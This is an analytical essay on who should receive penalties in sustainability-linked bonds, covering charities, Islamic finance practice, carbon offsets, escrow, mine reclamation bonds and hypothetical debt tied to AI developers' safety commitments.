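
Bondholders who are not paid a promised step-up can claim the money they have lost, but a charity may not know that it is owed anything. Ul Haq and Doumbia define the donation penalty as a payment to an organisation "of the issuer's choice", so no particular charity is promised the money until the issuer chooses one. To claim it, an environmental group would have to read the issuer's report, notice the missed target, find the bond's terms and then argue that the issuer should have chosen it.

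Naming the charity when the bond is issued would help it enforce the penalty. In English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 allows a third party to enforce a promise made for its benefit if the contract identifies it by name, class or description. Once the third party has told the promisor that it agrees, the contracting parties generally cannot cancel the promise without its consent. This would generally prevent the issuer and bondholders from waiving the penalty between themselves. However, English-law bonds routinely exclude the Act, so the drafters would have to omit that exclusion. Japan's Civil Code also lets a third party claim directly after it has told the promisor that it accepts the benefit. Under both laws, the charity has to know about the promise before it can accept it.

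Bondholders, or their trustee, might sue on the charity's behalf. They would get little from a claim for damages, because they lose no money when the issuer fails to donate. An English court could instead order the issuer to pay the charity. In *Beswick v Beswick*, a coal merchant sold his business to his nephew, who promised to pay the merchant's widow a weekly sum after the merchant died. The nephew stopped paying. In 1967 the House of Lords ordered him to keep his promise, although the merchant's estate, which brought the claim, had lost almost nothing.

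Bondholders can take legal action to enforce a donation, but they have little reason to, because they would pay the lawyers and the charity would receive the money. They may also no longer hold the bonds when the donations are due. Arakawa's five-year bond matures in November 2026, while its donations would run over the financial years 2026 to 2030. Once the company has repaid its investors, the later donations would depend only on its reputation and the terms it published.

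### Charities that want the money

A charity named to receive the penalty gains if the issuer misses its target, just as a bondholder gains from a coupon step-up. Most charities could not affect whether the issuer meets the target, and ¥20 million would be a small sum for a large international one. The incentive matters more for a small local group that might depend on the money, especially if it also advises the issuer on the environment or checks the issuer's data.

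Choosing the charity only after the company misses its target avoids giving any one charity a stake in failure. However, environmental groups are among those most likely to question a company's emissions figures, and if the company will soon decide which of them receives ¥20 million, they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. The prospect of a donation could make some of them less willing to criticize the company, even if nobody intended that.

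An independent body could choose the charity instead, under rules set when the bond is issued. The bond's terms could exclude any organisation that the issuer founded or funds, or that helps measure the issuer's performance. They could also require the charity to confirm publicly that it received the money. These safeguards would cost little compared with the reviews that issuers already commission, though they might cost more than they are worth for a penalty of ¥5 million.

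### Late-payment penalties in Islamic finance

Islamic banks have sent penalties to charity for a similar reason. Islamic law forbids lenders to charge interest, and most scholars apply the ban to any amount added to a debt for late payment. Without a penalty, customers who can pay may choose to wait, but a bank that keeps the penalty earns income that the law forbids.

The usual solution is for the customer to promise a sum to charity if they delay payment. Shari'ah Standard No. 3 of AAOIFI, a Bahrain-based body that sets standards for Islamic finance, allows a contract to include such a promise. The bank passes the money on, under the supervision of its own board of religious scholars. In Malaysia, the central bank's religious advisers allow banks to keep compensation for the actual loss that a late payment causes, but require them to give any further penalty to charity.

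For example, a customer who makes a $1,000 payment one month late might owe a $10 donation to charity. The bank gains nothing from the donation, but it has gone without its $1,000 for a month, so it has a strong reason to want payment on time. It also knows immediately when a payment is late and has a contractual right to demand the donation.

Donation clauses in sustainability-linked bonds (SLBs) send the penalty to charity, as in the Islamic model, but usually don't appoint anyone to collect it from the issuer. The issuer chooses the recipient and pays it directly, or may not pay at all. A bond could follow the Islamic model more closely by making the issuer owe the penalty to the bondholders' trustee, who would have to pass it to a named charity. The charity would not need to monitor the issuer's results, and the bondholders would still receive none of the money. Trustees normally refuse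 to sue unless someone covers their costs, so the bond's terms would also have to fund legal action, perhaps out of the penalty.

The bank's position differs from the trustee's because a late payment harms the bank, while a missed emissions target may not harm bondholders at all. The trustee would therefore be acting out of duty, without the bank's commercial interest in preventing the failure.

There is no clear evidence that this practice has shaped sustainability-linked sukuk, the Islamic-finance counterpart of SLBs, and issuers did not mention it in either of the reasons they gave Feldhütter and colleagues. The practice would suit some of these sukuk. If a sukuk is based on a sale with deferred payment, the parties fix the price when they sign, so raising the investors' return after a missed target could look like an increase in a debt. A lease is more flexible because the parties can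 agree on a formula for future rent. A donation would leave the investors' return unchanged in both cases.

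## Penalties spent on carbon offsets or held in escrow

Some issuers promise to buy carbon offsets instead of donating to charity, so that the penalty pays for emission cuts elsewhere. A charitable donation may be unrelated to the missed target.

A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. The project might protect a forest or supply efficient cooking stoves. A certifying body compares the project's emissions with an estimate of emissions without it, and issues credits for the difference. A buyer who wants to claim the tonnes must retire the credits by cancelling them in a registry, so that nobody can sell them again.

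### New World Development's 2021 bond

In January 2021 New World Development, a Hong Kong property developer, sold $200 million of ten-year notes with a 3.75% coupon. Clifford Chance (2021), which advised the banks on the sale, called it the world's first US dollar sustainability-linked bond from a property company. The target was to raise the share of renewable electricity used by the company's rental properties in the Greater Bay Area, around Hong Kong, Macau and Guangzhou, from below 1% to 100% by 30 June 2026, the end of its financial year. If the company missed the target, it would spend the equivalent of 25 basis points a year on carbon offsets from 2027 until the notes matured. Raconteur presented the bond as an example of companies questioning whether to reward investors for missed targets.

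The penalty is $500,000 a year, or about $2 million over the four years to 2031. IFR's *New World breaks new ESG ground* reports that the penalty depends on the principal still outstanding, so it would shrink if the company bought back some of the notes. A second SLB, for HK$1.5 billion, followed in February 2021, according to New World Development's *Sustainable Finance*. On the same terms, that bond would add about $480,000 a year in penalties.

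IFR estimated that the dollar notes yielded about 5 basis points less than fair value. That would save the company $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years, which is half of what it would spend on offsets if it missed its target.

The target date has passed, but the company does not appear to have published the result by early October 2026. Moody's Ratings' *New World Development Company Limited Second Party Opinion* (2026), dated a month before the deadline, found no material progress towards the target. Moody's expected the company to rely mainly on renewable energy certificates, which it considers less desirable than installing renewable power at the properties. A company can go from almost nothing to 100% by buying enough certificates, so the lack of progress in May does not mean that the company missed the target.

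Suppose the properties use 100,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. At $5 per megawatt-hour, certificates for all of it would cost $500,000 and save the company from buying about $2 million of offsets on the dollar notes. Buying certificates for that one year would cost less than the offsets at any price below $20 per megawatt-hour. New World Development (2026) says in its current framework for the bonds that it expects to maintain its performance after 2026, but the penalty depends on whether it meets the 2026 target.

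The company also has some control over which buildings count toward the target. It updated the list of properties in March 2026, three months before the deadline, and the framework allows further changes. New buildings join the list only after two full years of operation. According to Moody's Ratings, the measure covers about 43% of the floor area of the commercial rental properties the company manages directly. Each change to the list may be justified, but holders of an offset bond have little financial reason to question it.

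### How many tonnes the penalty buys

The penalty is a fixed sum of money, so the number of tonnes it can offset depends on the price of offsets. Continuing the example, suppose the grid emits half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour and the company has reached only 40% renewable electricity. The other 60,000 megawatt-hours cause 30,000 tonnes of emissions a year.

| Price per offset | Offsets bought with $500,000 | Share of the 30,000-tonne shortfall |
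|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100,000 | 333% |
| $20 | 25,000 | 83% |
| $100 | 5,000 | 17% |

The purchase matches the shortfall only if offsets cost about $16.67 each. The penalty is also the same regardless of the size of the miss. If the company had reached 99% renewable electricity, the shortfall would have been 500 tonnes, and the $500,000 penalty would have bought enough offsets at $20 each to cover fifty times that amount.

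A bond could instead require the issuer to buy one offset for every tonne of the shortfall. The penalty would then grow with the size of the miss, so a narrow miss would cost very little. But the issuer's loss would also depend on the price of offsets, which would make it unpredictable. Covering 30,000 tonnes would cost $150,000 at $5 per offset and $3 million at $100. The issuer would also save money by buying the cheapest offsets the bond's terms allowed, whereas with a fixed sum it spends the same whatever it buys. A minimum price per tonne would limit both problems.

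### Whether the issuer can use the offsets

A company that spends its penalty on carbon offsets owns the offsets, whereas a donation to charity brings it nothing back directly. As with donations, the penalty may replace spending the company had already planned. If it had budgeted $200,000 a year for offsets, a $500,000 penalty spent on them would add only $300,000 to its planned spending.

New World's main climate targets leave little room for this. According to New World Development's *Corporate Sustainability Report* (2025), they include cutting emissions from its own operations and purchased energy by 42% by 2030, and reaching net zero by 2050. The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate targets, has approved them, and its rules do not let companies count offsets towards such cuts. The long-term target also requires a 99.6% reduction in the emissions it covers,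 which leaves almost nothing to offset.

A company can count renewable energy certificates towards its own climate target for purchased energy as well as the bond's target. Offsets bought as a penalty count towards neither, which gives the company an extra reason to meet the bond's target.

Offsets could still support looser claims that the framework does not prohibit, for example that a shopping centre or an event is "carbon neutral". An EU directive adopted in 2024 bans claims that a product is climate neutral because the seller has bought offsets, but lets companies advertise that they have paid for offset projects. The directive would not cover a Hong Kong landlord's statements to local tenants.

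A more basic gap is that the framework commits New World to retiring the separately traded energy certificates it uses, but mentions only buying offsets, not retiring them. A company that bought $500,000 of credits and resold them for $450,000 would lose only $50,000. The notes' full legal terms may prevent this, and New World has given no sign of planning it.

A tighter clause would require the issuer to retire the offsets in the bond's name by a fixed date, and bar it from using them in any claim of its own. Offset registries publish retirements, so anyone could check that the issuer had complied. With a donation, they would usually have to rely on the issuer or the charity to report it.

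### Whether the offsets cut emissions

The framework says the offsets will come from reputable sources such as the international certifier Gold Standard and China's national scheme. A well-known certifier offers some protection against fraud, but researchers have found that many certified credits represent much smaller emissions cuts than claimed.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimated that less than 16% of the credits issued represented real emission reductions. The share was 11% for cooking stoves and 68% for destroying HFC-23, an industrial gas. The paper found no statistically significant reduction from Chinese wind farms, which suggests that developers would have built many of them without the credits.

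If 16% of credits represent real reductions, the 25,000 offsets in the example would cut emissions by 4,000 tonnes. Covering the whole 30,000-tonne shortfall would take 187,500 credits and cost $3.75 million a year at $20 each. The estimate does not apply to every credit on sale today, because many of the projects date from older schemes and China reopened its national scheme in 2024 with new rules. A careful buyer could also do better than the average.

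The issuer loses the same $500,000 whether the credits are good or worthless, so poor offsets do not weaken its incentive to meet the target. Their quality matters if the issuer presents the purchase as making up for the missed target. But an issuer that cannot use the credits itself has little reason to pay for better ones, and announcing the purchase of 100,000 tonnes sounds more impressive than announcing 5,000 for the same money. An independent buyer, following rules set when the bond is issued, would have less reason to favor quantity over quality.

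Offset sellers gain from a miss, but probably by much less than the full penalty, because they have to pay for the offset projects. A seller also usually can't know in advance that the issuer will buy from it. Sellers therefore have less reason than a named charity to hope for a miss.

### If the issuer runs short of money

New World's finances show another weakness in a promise to buy offsets later. On 6 October 2026 it offered to exchange notes due in 2027 and 2028 for up to $600 million of new secured notes, according to The Business Times' *Hong Kong property developer New World seeks more time to pay bonds*. The new notes would pay 7.375%. The offer excludes the 2031 SLB, but it shows how little an extra 25 basis points matters to a company in this position.

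If the company became insolvent, bondholders would claim their principal and unpaid interest. Nobody would have a similar claim to the money for offsets, because the company has not promised it to any particular seller. A liquidator collecting money for creditors would therefore have no reason to buy offsets.

The penalty can also end without insolvency. It lasts only until the company redeems the notes, so exchanging the 2031 notes for new debt would end it, and the noteholders would not lose a step-up.

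Putting the money out of the issuer's reach before it is needed would solve much of this problem.

### Three uses of an escrow account

An escrow account is held by an independent agent, often a bank, which releases the money only on conditions the parties agreed to in advance. The agent normally acts on a document, such as a certificate from an outside reviewer, and does not itself judge whether the issuer met its target.

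People who suggest escrow for a sustainability penalty may mean quite different arrangements. The table compares them for a sum of $10 million, assuming the issuer borrows at 6% and the account earns 3%.

| Arrangement | When the issuer pays in | After a success | After a miss | Issuer's loss from a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair fund | After the miss | The issuer pays nothing | The money pays for work on the missed target | $10 million, less the value of the work to the issuer |
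| Returnable deposit | When it sells the bond | The agent returns the money | The agent keeps the money until the issuer meets the target | $300,000 for each year of delay |
| Forfeitable deposit | When it sells the bond | The agent returns the money | The agent pays a third party | $10 million |

None of these is a standard SLB penalty. Feldhütter and colleagues' count of SLBs has no category for escrow, though a few bonds with escrows could be among those with complex terms or missing information. SLBs with a true escrow would be rare, if any exist. This is likely in part because of cost, since an issuer with a step-up pays nothing extra until it misses its target, while an escrow deposit ties up its money from the start.

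### Spending the penalty on the missed target

Clifford Chance's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2020) describes loans in which a borrower that misses its target pays the extra interest into an account that it may use only for environmental, social or governance purposes. The lenders do not gain from the miss, and the borrower has more money to improve its performance. The paper names no borrowers and does not mention an independent agent holding the money. If the borrower holds the account itself, the arrangement is a restricted account rather than an escrow.

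A penalty that the borrower must spend on its own equipment may cost it very little. Suppose a factory owner misses an emissions target and must spend $10 million on heat pumps. If the pumps will save the owner $6 million in fuel, the penalty costs $4 million. If the owner had already decided to buy them, the penalty costs nothing, because the owner would have spent the money anyway.

The borrower may even profit from the delay. If meeting the target on time required $10 million of work, a borrower that put the work off for two years and then paid for it through the account would save about $1.1 million at 6% interest, before subtracting any fuel savings it missed.

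An escrow agent could prevent some abuses by paying suppliers directly and asking for invoices, but it could not easily tell whether the borrower would have bought the same equipment anyway. A clause could require spending above a budget fixed when the loan was signed, but a borrower that knew about the rule could set the budget low. It would be simpler to require the borrower to complete the original work at its own expense and pay a separate penalty to someone else.

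A repair fund makes more sense if the aim is to correct the failure rather than deter it. A company might miss a target because its managers kept diverting the money to other projects, and a restricted account would stop them from doing so again. Clifford Chance also mentions requiring the borrower to draw up a corrective plan, which serves much the same purpose without an account but doesn't ensure that the money to carry it out will be available.

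The fund offers little protection if the borrower becomes insolvent. It is empty until the borrower misses a target, and after that, money in the borrower's own account will usually be available to its creditors unless the lenders have security over it or a trust sets it aside for the work. Lenders with security could end up receiving the penalty themselves.

### Deposits made in advance

With a returnable deposit, the issuer gets its money back if it eventually meets the target. Its loss from a miss is the cost of waiting, or $300,000 a year in the example. It would also bear that cost in the years before the target date, so a five-year deposit costs $1.5 million even if the issuer meets the target on time. That $1.5 million does nothing to encourage effort, because the issuer pays it whether or not it meets the target.

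The deposit is a serious penalty only if the issuer can lose it. Under the effort condition described earlier, and ignoring discounting, a $10 million forfeiture would justify spending up to $2.5 million on work that cut the chance of a miss by 25 percentage points. A step-up of the same total value would give the same incentive to a company certain to survive. The deposit strengthens the incentive most when the company might be unable to pay later, because its managers cannot count on insolvency to cancel the penalty.

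A forfeitable deposit also means the charity doesn't have to collect the donation from the issuer, because the money has already left the issuer. The agreement still needs a rule for disputed cases. If the agent returns the money unless someone proves a miss, the issuer benefits from vague figures and delay. Ebara's donation clause avoids this by treating an unconfirmed result as a miss. The agreement should also stop the issuer and bondholders from instructing the agent to release the money without the charity's consent.

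Insolvency law generally keeps money in a properly drafted escrow away from the issuer's creditors while the escrow's conditions are unresolved, but the creditors inherit the issuer's right to get the money back if it meets the target. For example, a bankrupt steelmaker that shuts its furnaces will easily meet an emissions target. The agent would then return the deposit for the benefit of creditors, including the bondholders, who could therefore be expected to argue that the target had been met.

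The contract could rule this out by requiring a minimum level of production. Courts in England and the United States may refuse to enforce a term that strips a company of its assets because it has become insolvent, so the contract should make the issuer forfeit the deposit for missing the target, not simply for becoming insolvent.

An issuer could avoid tying up cash by giving the agent a bank guarantee. The bank would pay after a miss and then try to recover the money from the issuer. It would charge a fee and might demand collateral. Unlike bondholders with a step-up, the bank would have a financial interest in the issuer meeting its target, because it would lose money if the issuer missed and could not repay the bank.

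### Mine reclamation bonds

Mining regulators have decades of experience with money posted in advance. Under the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, an American coal company must provide a reclamation bond, which is a guarantee and not a loan, before it can receive a mining permit. If the company abandons the mine without restoring the land, the regulator claims the money and uses it to restore it.

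The law requires the bond to cover the regulator's cost of finishing the restoration. The regulator can release up to 60% after the company has refilled and regraded the land, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five more years, or ten in dry regions, in case the restoration fails. This is closest to the returnable deposit, except that the regulator can spend the money if the company abandons the restoration.

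The size of the bond determines whether it works as a penalty. If restoring a mine costs $10 million and the bond is worth $8 million, a company that walks away saves $2 million, before counting other consequences, such as losing the right to new permits. If the bond is worth $12 million, the company loses $2 million by walking away. So money spent on work the company already owed can deter it from walking away, but only if the company loses more than it saves by not doing the work.

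Some evidence suggests that posting money changes behaviour. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to provide similar bonds. Producers that could previously have escaped their clean-up costs through bankruptcy now had to put up money or find someone to guarantee those costs. Some small producers with poor environmental records left the industry, and environmental results improved.

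But reclamation bonds have often been too small to cover the clean-up. At Summitville, a Colorado gold mine whose owner went bankrupt in 1992, the state held a bond worth less than $10 million, while the public clean-up has cost more than $150 million. The mine had leaked acidic, metal-laden water, and dealing with that costs far more than moving earth and planting grass.

Appalachian Voices, an environmental group, estimated in 2021 that restoring coal mines in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion, against about $3.8 billion of bonds. The difference suggests that the bonds would be inadequate if many companies failed together, as they might when demand for coal falls. It does not predict what taxpayers will pay, because many of the companies will restore their own mines.

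Some of the guarantees were only the mining companies' own promises. Regulators let financially strong companies "self-bond", without cash or an outside guarantor. When Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in 2015, it had $411 million of self-bonds in Wyoming. The state settled for a priority claim of up to $61 million. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress end self-bonding. An SLB issuer's promise to buy offsets is also worth least when the issuer is in trouble.

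Regulators may also hesitate to claim a bond that is too small, because doing so makes them responsible for the work. In 2020 West Virginia's regulator asked a court to appoint a receiver to run the mines of a failing company, ERP Environmental Fund. The regulator warned that revoking the company's permits could overwhelm the state's own reclamation fund. An escrow agent that only passes money to a charity would not face that problem, because it takes on no work when it declares a miss.

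A regulator can ask engineers to estimate the cost of restoring a hillside, but an SLB issuer's missed target has no equivalent cost unless the bond defines one, such as the cost of permanently removing the excess emissions. That would probably be far more than a 25-basis-point step-up, and few issuers would be willing to deposit it in advance.

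## Who would receive the penalty under debt linked to AI safety targets

AI safety-linked debt would cost an AI developer more or less depending on whether it met stated safety targets. No developer appears to have issued any, and nobody appears to have published a detailed proposal. Any account of how it would work therefore has to apply findings about sustainability-linked debt to companies with very different risks. The closest published ideas are for AI catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a disaster.

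### AI catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds to cover disasters too large for ordinary insurers, such as an AI-run cyberattack that badly damages a power grid. As with the catastrophe bonds insurers sell, a separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral, and the developer would pay a high yearly coupon.

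The coupon would include a surcharge that rises as the developer's safety practices get worse, as measured by an independent index. The surcharge is a holder-paid penalty, but these holders also lose money if poor safety leads to a disaster. The proposal sets the coupon with this formula:

Coupon = expected yearly loss × (1 + risk multiple)

With an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, the coupon is 10% to 14% of the collateral. At a multiple of four, investors collect 10%, lose an average of 2% to disasters and keep 8%. If worse safety practices raised the expected loss to 3% and the surcharge followed the same formula, investors would collect 15% and keep an average of 12%, so they would earn more from the riskier developer. The extra income is meant to compensate them for a higher chance of losing everything, and a cautious investor might still prefer the safer developer.

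According to the proposal, some investors would hold the bonds while betting against technology shares, since a serious AI disaster would probably lower the value of both. An investor who placed a large enough bet would profit from the disaster, just as a creditor who holds too many credit default swaps can profit from a borrower's default.

AI Frontiers estimates that five developers each paying $10 million a year could initially support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. That may be far too little, because IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. According to his AI Frontiers profile, Daniel Reti, who wrote the catastrophe bond proposal, runs a startup that measures AI risk, so he might benefit from demand for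 a safety index.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar bond for harm from today's AI systems. The developer would define the harmful event itself, and the investors' principal would compensate the victims if it happened. The paper models an investor who can buy either this bond or a risk-free asset. Leaving out the investor's dislike of risk, the two are equally attractive when:

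R = r / (1 − q)

q is the chance of the harmful event, R is what the bond repays per dollar if that event doesn't happen, and r is what the risk-free asset repays per dollar. If the risk-free asset earns 4%, the bond must offer about 6.1% when q is 2% and 8.3% when q is 4%. A developer that investors consider safer can therefore borrow at a lower interest rate.

This gives the developer a reason to be careful before it sells the bond, but a much weaker one afterwards, because the yield is then fixed and the money that goes to victims comes from the investors. A developer that relaxes its safety practices after the sale mainly faces higher yields on its next bond. A penalty for weakening a commitment after the sale would strengthen the incentive.

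Researchers disagree about whether anyone can price these risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research centre GovAI, lists catastrophe bonds, government backstops and a mutual insurer for developers as possible tools for catastrophic AI risk. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* identifies the lack of historical data as the main difficulty. A fixed step-up is easier to set because its size need not depend on the chance of a disaster. Buyers would still have to guess how likely the developer is to owe it.

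### Who lends to AI developers

The arguments for and against paying the penalty to lenders depend on who the lenders are. In late 2026, AI developers were borrowing from banks, private credit funds, bond buyers and their own suppliers, and many of these lenders had other interests in the borrower.

The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) reports that a group of banks led by Morgan Stanley agreed in September to a $15 billion credit line for Anthropic. The interest margin depends on Anthropic's credit rating, from 0.75 percentage points for an A rating to 1.25 points for BBB−, the lowest investment grade. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, the difference between these two margins would be $75 million a year. These banks therefore already have a contract under which they receive more interest if the borrower's creditworthiness worsens, although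 the margin isn't tied to safety.

Banks may also want other business from the developers. Morgan Stanley is one of the two banks leading Anthropic's stock-market listing, according to IBTimes Australia. Reuters' *BofA extends first $520 million loan to OpenAI ahead of IPO* reported in July 2026 that Bank of America was seeking advisory roles on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's listings.

Much of the private credit pays for chips. A separate company borrows to buy them and leases them to the developer. In one deal for Anthropic, Blackstone's funds were to lend $9 billion at a 10% coupon, according to Mint's *Anthropic offers Blackstone double-digit yield in chip-financing deal*. Their loan is junior debt, which is repaid only after senior lenders are. The chip designer Broadcom was to guarantee about $42 billion of senior debt, so those lenders would lose much less than Blackstone if Anthropic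 failed.

A safety penalty in an AI developer's own bonds would not go to investors who instead lend to the developer's owners or to related projects. For example, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, sold $11.1 billion of bonds at interest rates of 7.125% to 9.75% to help pay for its stake in OpenAI (The Straits Times, *SoftBank raises $14.2 billion in world’s biggest high-yield corporate bond sale*, 2026). *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* (DiMauro and Hoffman, 2026) describes debt with high interest rates and a credit-rating provision, issued for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway.

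Suppliers can be both lenders and shareholders. According to The Business Times, at the end of June Anthropic owed Amazon $6.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares, and it could borrow another $77 billion through such notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* says the Broadcom loan would help Anthropic pay for a five-year, $125.2 billion lease of computing capacity.

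OpenAI has relied much more on selling shares than on bank loans. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that it raised $122 billion in its March round alone. Reuters described Bank of America's $520 million credit line as one of the company's largest loans. A penalty attached only to OpenAI's bank debt would therefore affect a small part of its funding.

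### A $10 billion bond tied to a safety commitment

Suppose a developer sells a five-year, $10 billion bond whose interest rate rises by 25 basis points if the developer weakens a published safety commitment. If it does so after one year, the penalty is $25 million a year, or $100 million over the remaining four years.

Developers already publish suitable commitments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are insufficient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

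If a bond's target copied the old pledge, the new exception would count as a miss. A broader test of whether the policy as a whole had become weaker would be harder to apply, because Anthropic rewrote the entire document around safety roadmaps and risk reports. A developer could argue that new duties like these make up for a lost pledge, or that if it alone paused, it would only let less careful rivals get ahead.

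Testing one fixed sentence avoids that argument, but could punish a developer for replacing a poor commitment with a better one. The bond could allow a replacement if an independent reviewer confirmed that the new commitment was at least as demanding, as ICMA recommends for recalculated emissions targets. It would also need a test for a developer that keeps the wording of its commitment but doesn't follow it.

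A $25 million penalty would be too small to enforce an expensive pledge. If a pause would delay $1 billion of revenue a month, the penalty would equal less than one day of that revenue, and a penalty ten times as large would equal about a week. A larger penalty would discourage the developer more, but it would also matter more who received it.

### What bondholders would gain and lose

An investor holding $100 million of the bond would receive an extra $250,000 a year if the issuer missed its target. As with an emissions target, a rise in the issuer's spread about as large as the step-up would cancel the gain. For an AI developer, though, a weaker safety commitment could raise or lower the risk of default.

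Missing a safety target might make a ruinous incident more likely, but it might also make an ordinary business failure less likely, because pausing development costs money. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its listing documents that poor management of safety risks could damage its finances. Anthropic also warns that slower growth could lead to defaults, because many of its computing costs are fixed while its revenue depends on usage.

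The bondholders' expected yearly gain from a weaker commitment is therefore:

H + D × (b − a)

H is the penalty the lenders receive, and D is the amount they lose in a default. The yearly chance of a ruinous incident rises by a, and the yearly chance of an ordinary business failure falls by b. If the lenders recover 35% of their money after a default, D is $6.5 billion. The figures below are invented.

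| Change in yearly default risk | Bondholders receive the $25 million | A third party receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident risk up 0.5 points, business risk unchanged | −$7.5 million | −$32.5 million |
| Incident risk up 0.5 points, business risk down 0.5 points | +$25 million | $0 |
| Incident risk up 0.2 points, business risk down 0.5 points | +$44.5 million | +$19.5 million |

If only the incident risk changes, bondholders lose overall once it rises by more than about 0.38 percentage points a year, or one chance in 260. In the last row, they prefer the weaker commitment even if a third party receives the penalty. Redirecting the penalty means bondholders are no longer paid when the borrower misses its target, but it doesn't give them a reason to want safety if they expect caution to hurt the borrower's business.

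Bondholders also cannot lose more than they lent. A disaster that causes $100 billion of damage would cost them at most $10 billion, and lenders with a guarantee from Broadcom may lose less. Bondholders therefore have less financial interest in avoiding a disaster than the public does.

Large, diversified investors have more at stake. Mint reports that New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds with more than $325 billion, urged Anthropic to delay its listing until it had addressed his safety concerns. Suppose a fund of that size owned $100 million of the bond. An AI disaster that cut the value of all its investments by 1% would cost the fund $3.25 billion. If the weaker commitment raised the annual probability of such a disaster by 1 in 13,000, the expected loss would cancel out the $250,000 step-up.

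### Lenders that also own shares

For a lender with a large shareholding, the step-up may hardly matter. Suppose a supplier owns $1 billion of the bond and 5% of a developer worth $1 trillion. It would receive $2.5 million a year from the penalty but bear $1.25 million of the cost through its shares, for a net gain of $5 million over four years. Its shares are worth $50 billion, so a 0.01% fall in their price would cancel that gain.

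Such a lender would favour the weaker commitment if it expected faster development to raise the share price, but oppose it if it was more worried about an accident. The comptroller, Mark Levine, raised that worry when he said a catastrophic incident after the listing would be "terrible for their stock".

Convertible notes can make risk more attractive to lenders. Suppose a lender can take $1 billion in cash or shares now worth $1 billion. With a cautious safety policy, the shares keep their value. With a riskier policy, they are equally likely to rise to $1.6 billion or fall to $400 million, so their average value is still $1 billion. The lender would take the shares after a rise and the cash after a fall, and receive $1.3 billion on average. If the bad outcome were instead a bankruptcy in which the lender recovered only $350 million, its average would be $975 million, slightly less than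 under the cautious policy.

A supplier also wants to keep selling to the borrower. A 25-basis-point penalty on a fully drawn $42 billion loan would pay Broadcom $105 million a year, while Anthropic's lease commitment averages about $25 billion a year. Broadcom would therefore have far more reason to care about Anthropic's demand for chips than about a safety penalty. Amazon's position is more complicated because Nairametrics reports that it also committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and it could lose on that investment if a weaker safety commitment helped Anthropic overtake OpenAI.

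These suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic's safety policy. According to IBTimes Australia, strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and an independent trust elects most of the board. But suppliers can exert pressure in other ways. Reuters reports that Anthropic warns in its listing documents of "potential conflicts of interest" in Broadcom's two roles and says Broadcom's decisions on prices and hardware could affect Anthropic's access to computing. There is no public sign that any supplier pressed Anthropic to change its policy in February.

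### Comparing six recipients

The table compares bondholders with five other possible recipients. A good recipient would have little influence over the result, no ties to the developer, both a reason and a legal right to claim the money, and no way to return it.

| Recipient | Influence over the result | Independence from the developer | Reason and right to enforce | Value that may return to the developer |
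|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondholders | Usually little; more if they supply the developer | Mixed, since some own shares or want its business | Strong reason, clear right | A supplier could lower its prices |
| Safety research fund | Little, if it evaluates no developers | Hard to secure in a small field | Strong reason; the bond must name it | Useful research, or savings on its own research |
| People harmed by incidents | Almost none | Usually good | Strong reason, but only once someone can identify them | A reduction in damages it already owes |
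| Public body | Large for a regulator, small for a treasury | Fair, though governments also buy and promote AI | Strong powers, modest reason | Little |
| Escrow account for remedial work | Depends on who approves the work | Poor if the developer chooses the work | Weak, unless someone else has a duty to claim | Possibly most of the money |
| Outside evaluator | Decisive | Poor if the developer hires it | Strong reason, but it would judge its own claim | Little |

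Bondholders have the clearest right to the money and a financial reason to check whether the developer owes it, but they may not have the information to do so. Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say* reports that some lenders turned down part of an earlier chip deal because they had not seen the company's finances in detail. Lenders who could not get financial figures would probably also struggle to get internal safety records, though they could still compare two versions of a published policy.

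A safety research fund could spend the penalty on reducing the danger the commitment addressed. But leading developers spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance, according to AI Frontiers. A developer that paid a $25 million penalty could cut that budget by the same amount and lose nothing, just as a company that owes its penalty to charity can relabel its usual donations. The fund could make such offsetting harder by paying for work the developer would not fund itself, such as independent studies of its failures. Researchers who need the developer's permission to study its models may also hesitate to criticise it, even if the fund pays their salaries.

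People harmed by AI have a strong moral claim to the money, but a change of policy has no identifiable victims on the day it happens. AI Frontiers mentions seven families who sued developers in November 2025, alleging that chatbots had caused psychosis or encouraged suicide. Their cases have no obvious connection to a pledge about pausing development. The bond would have to define which harms count, and perhaps hold the money until one occurs. It should also prevent the developer from subtracting the penalty from what it already owes victims. Otherwise, a developer that owed victims $40 million and paid a $25 million penalty would still pay only $40 million in total, so the penalty would cost it nothing.

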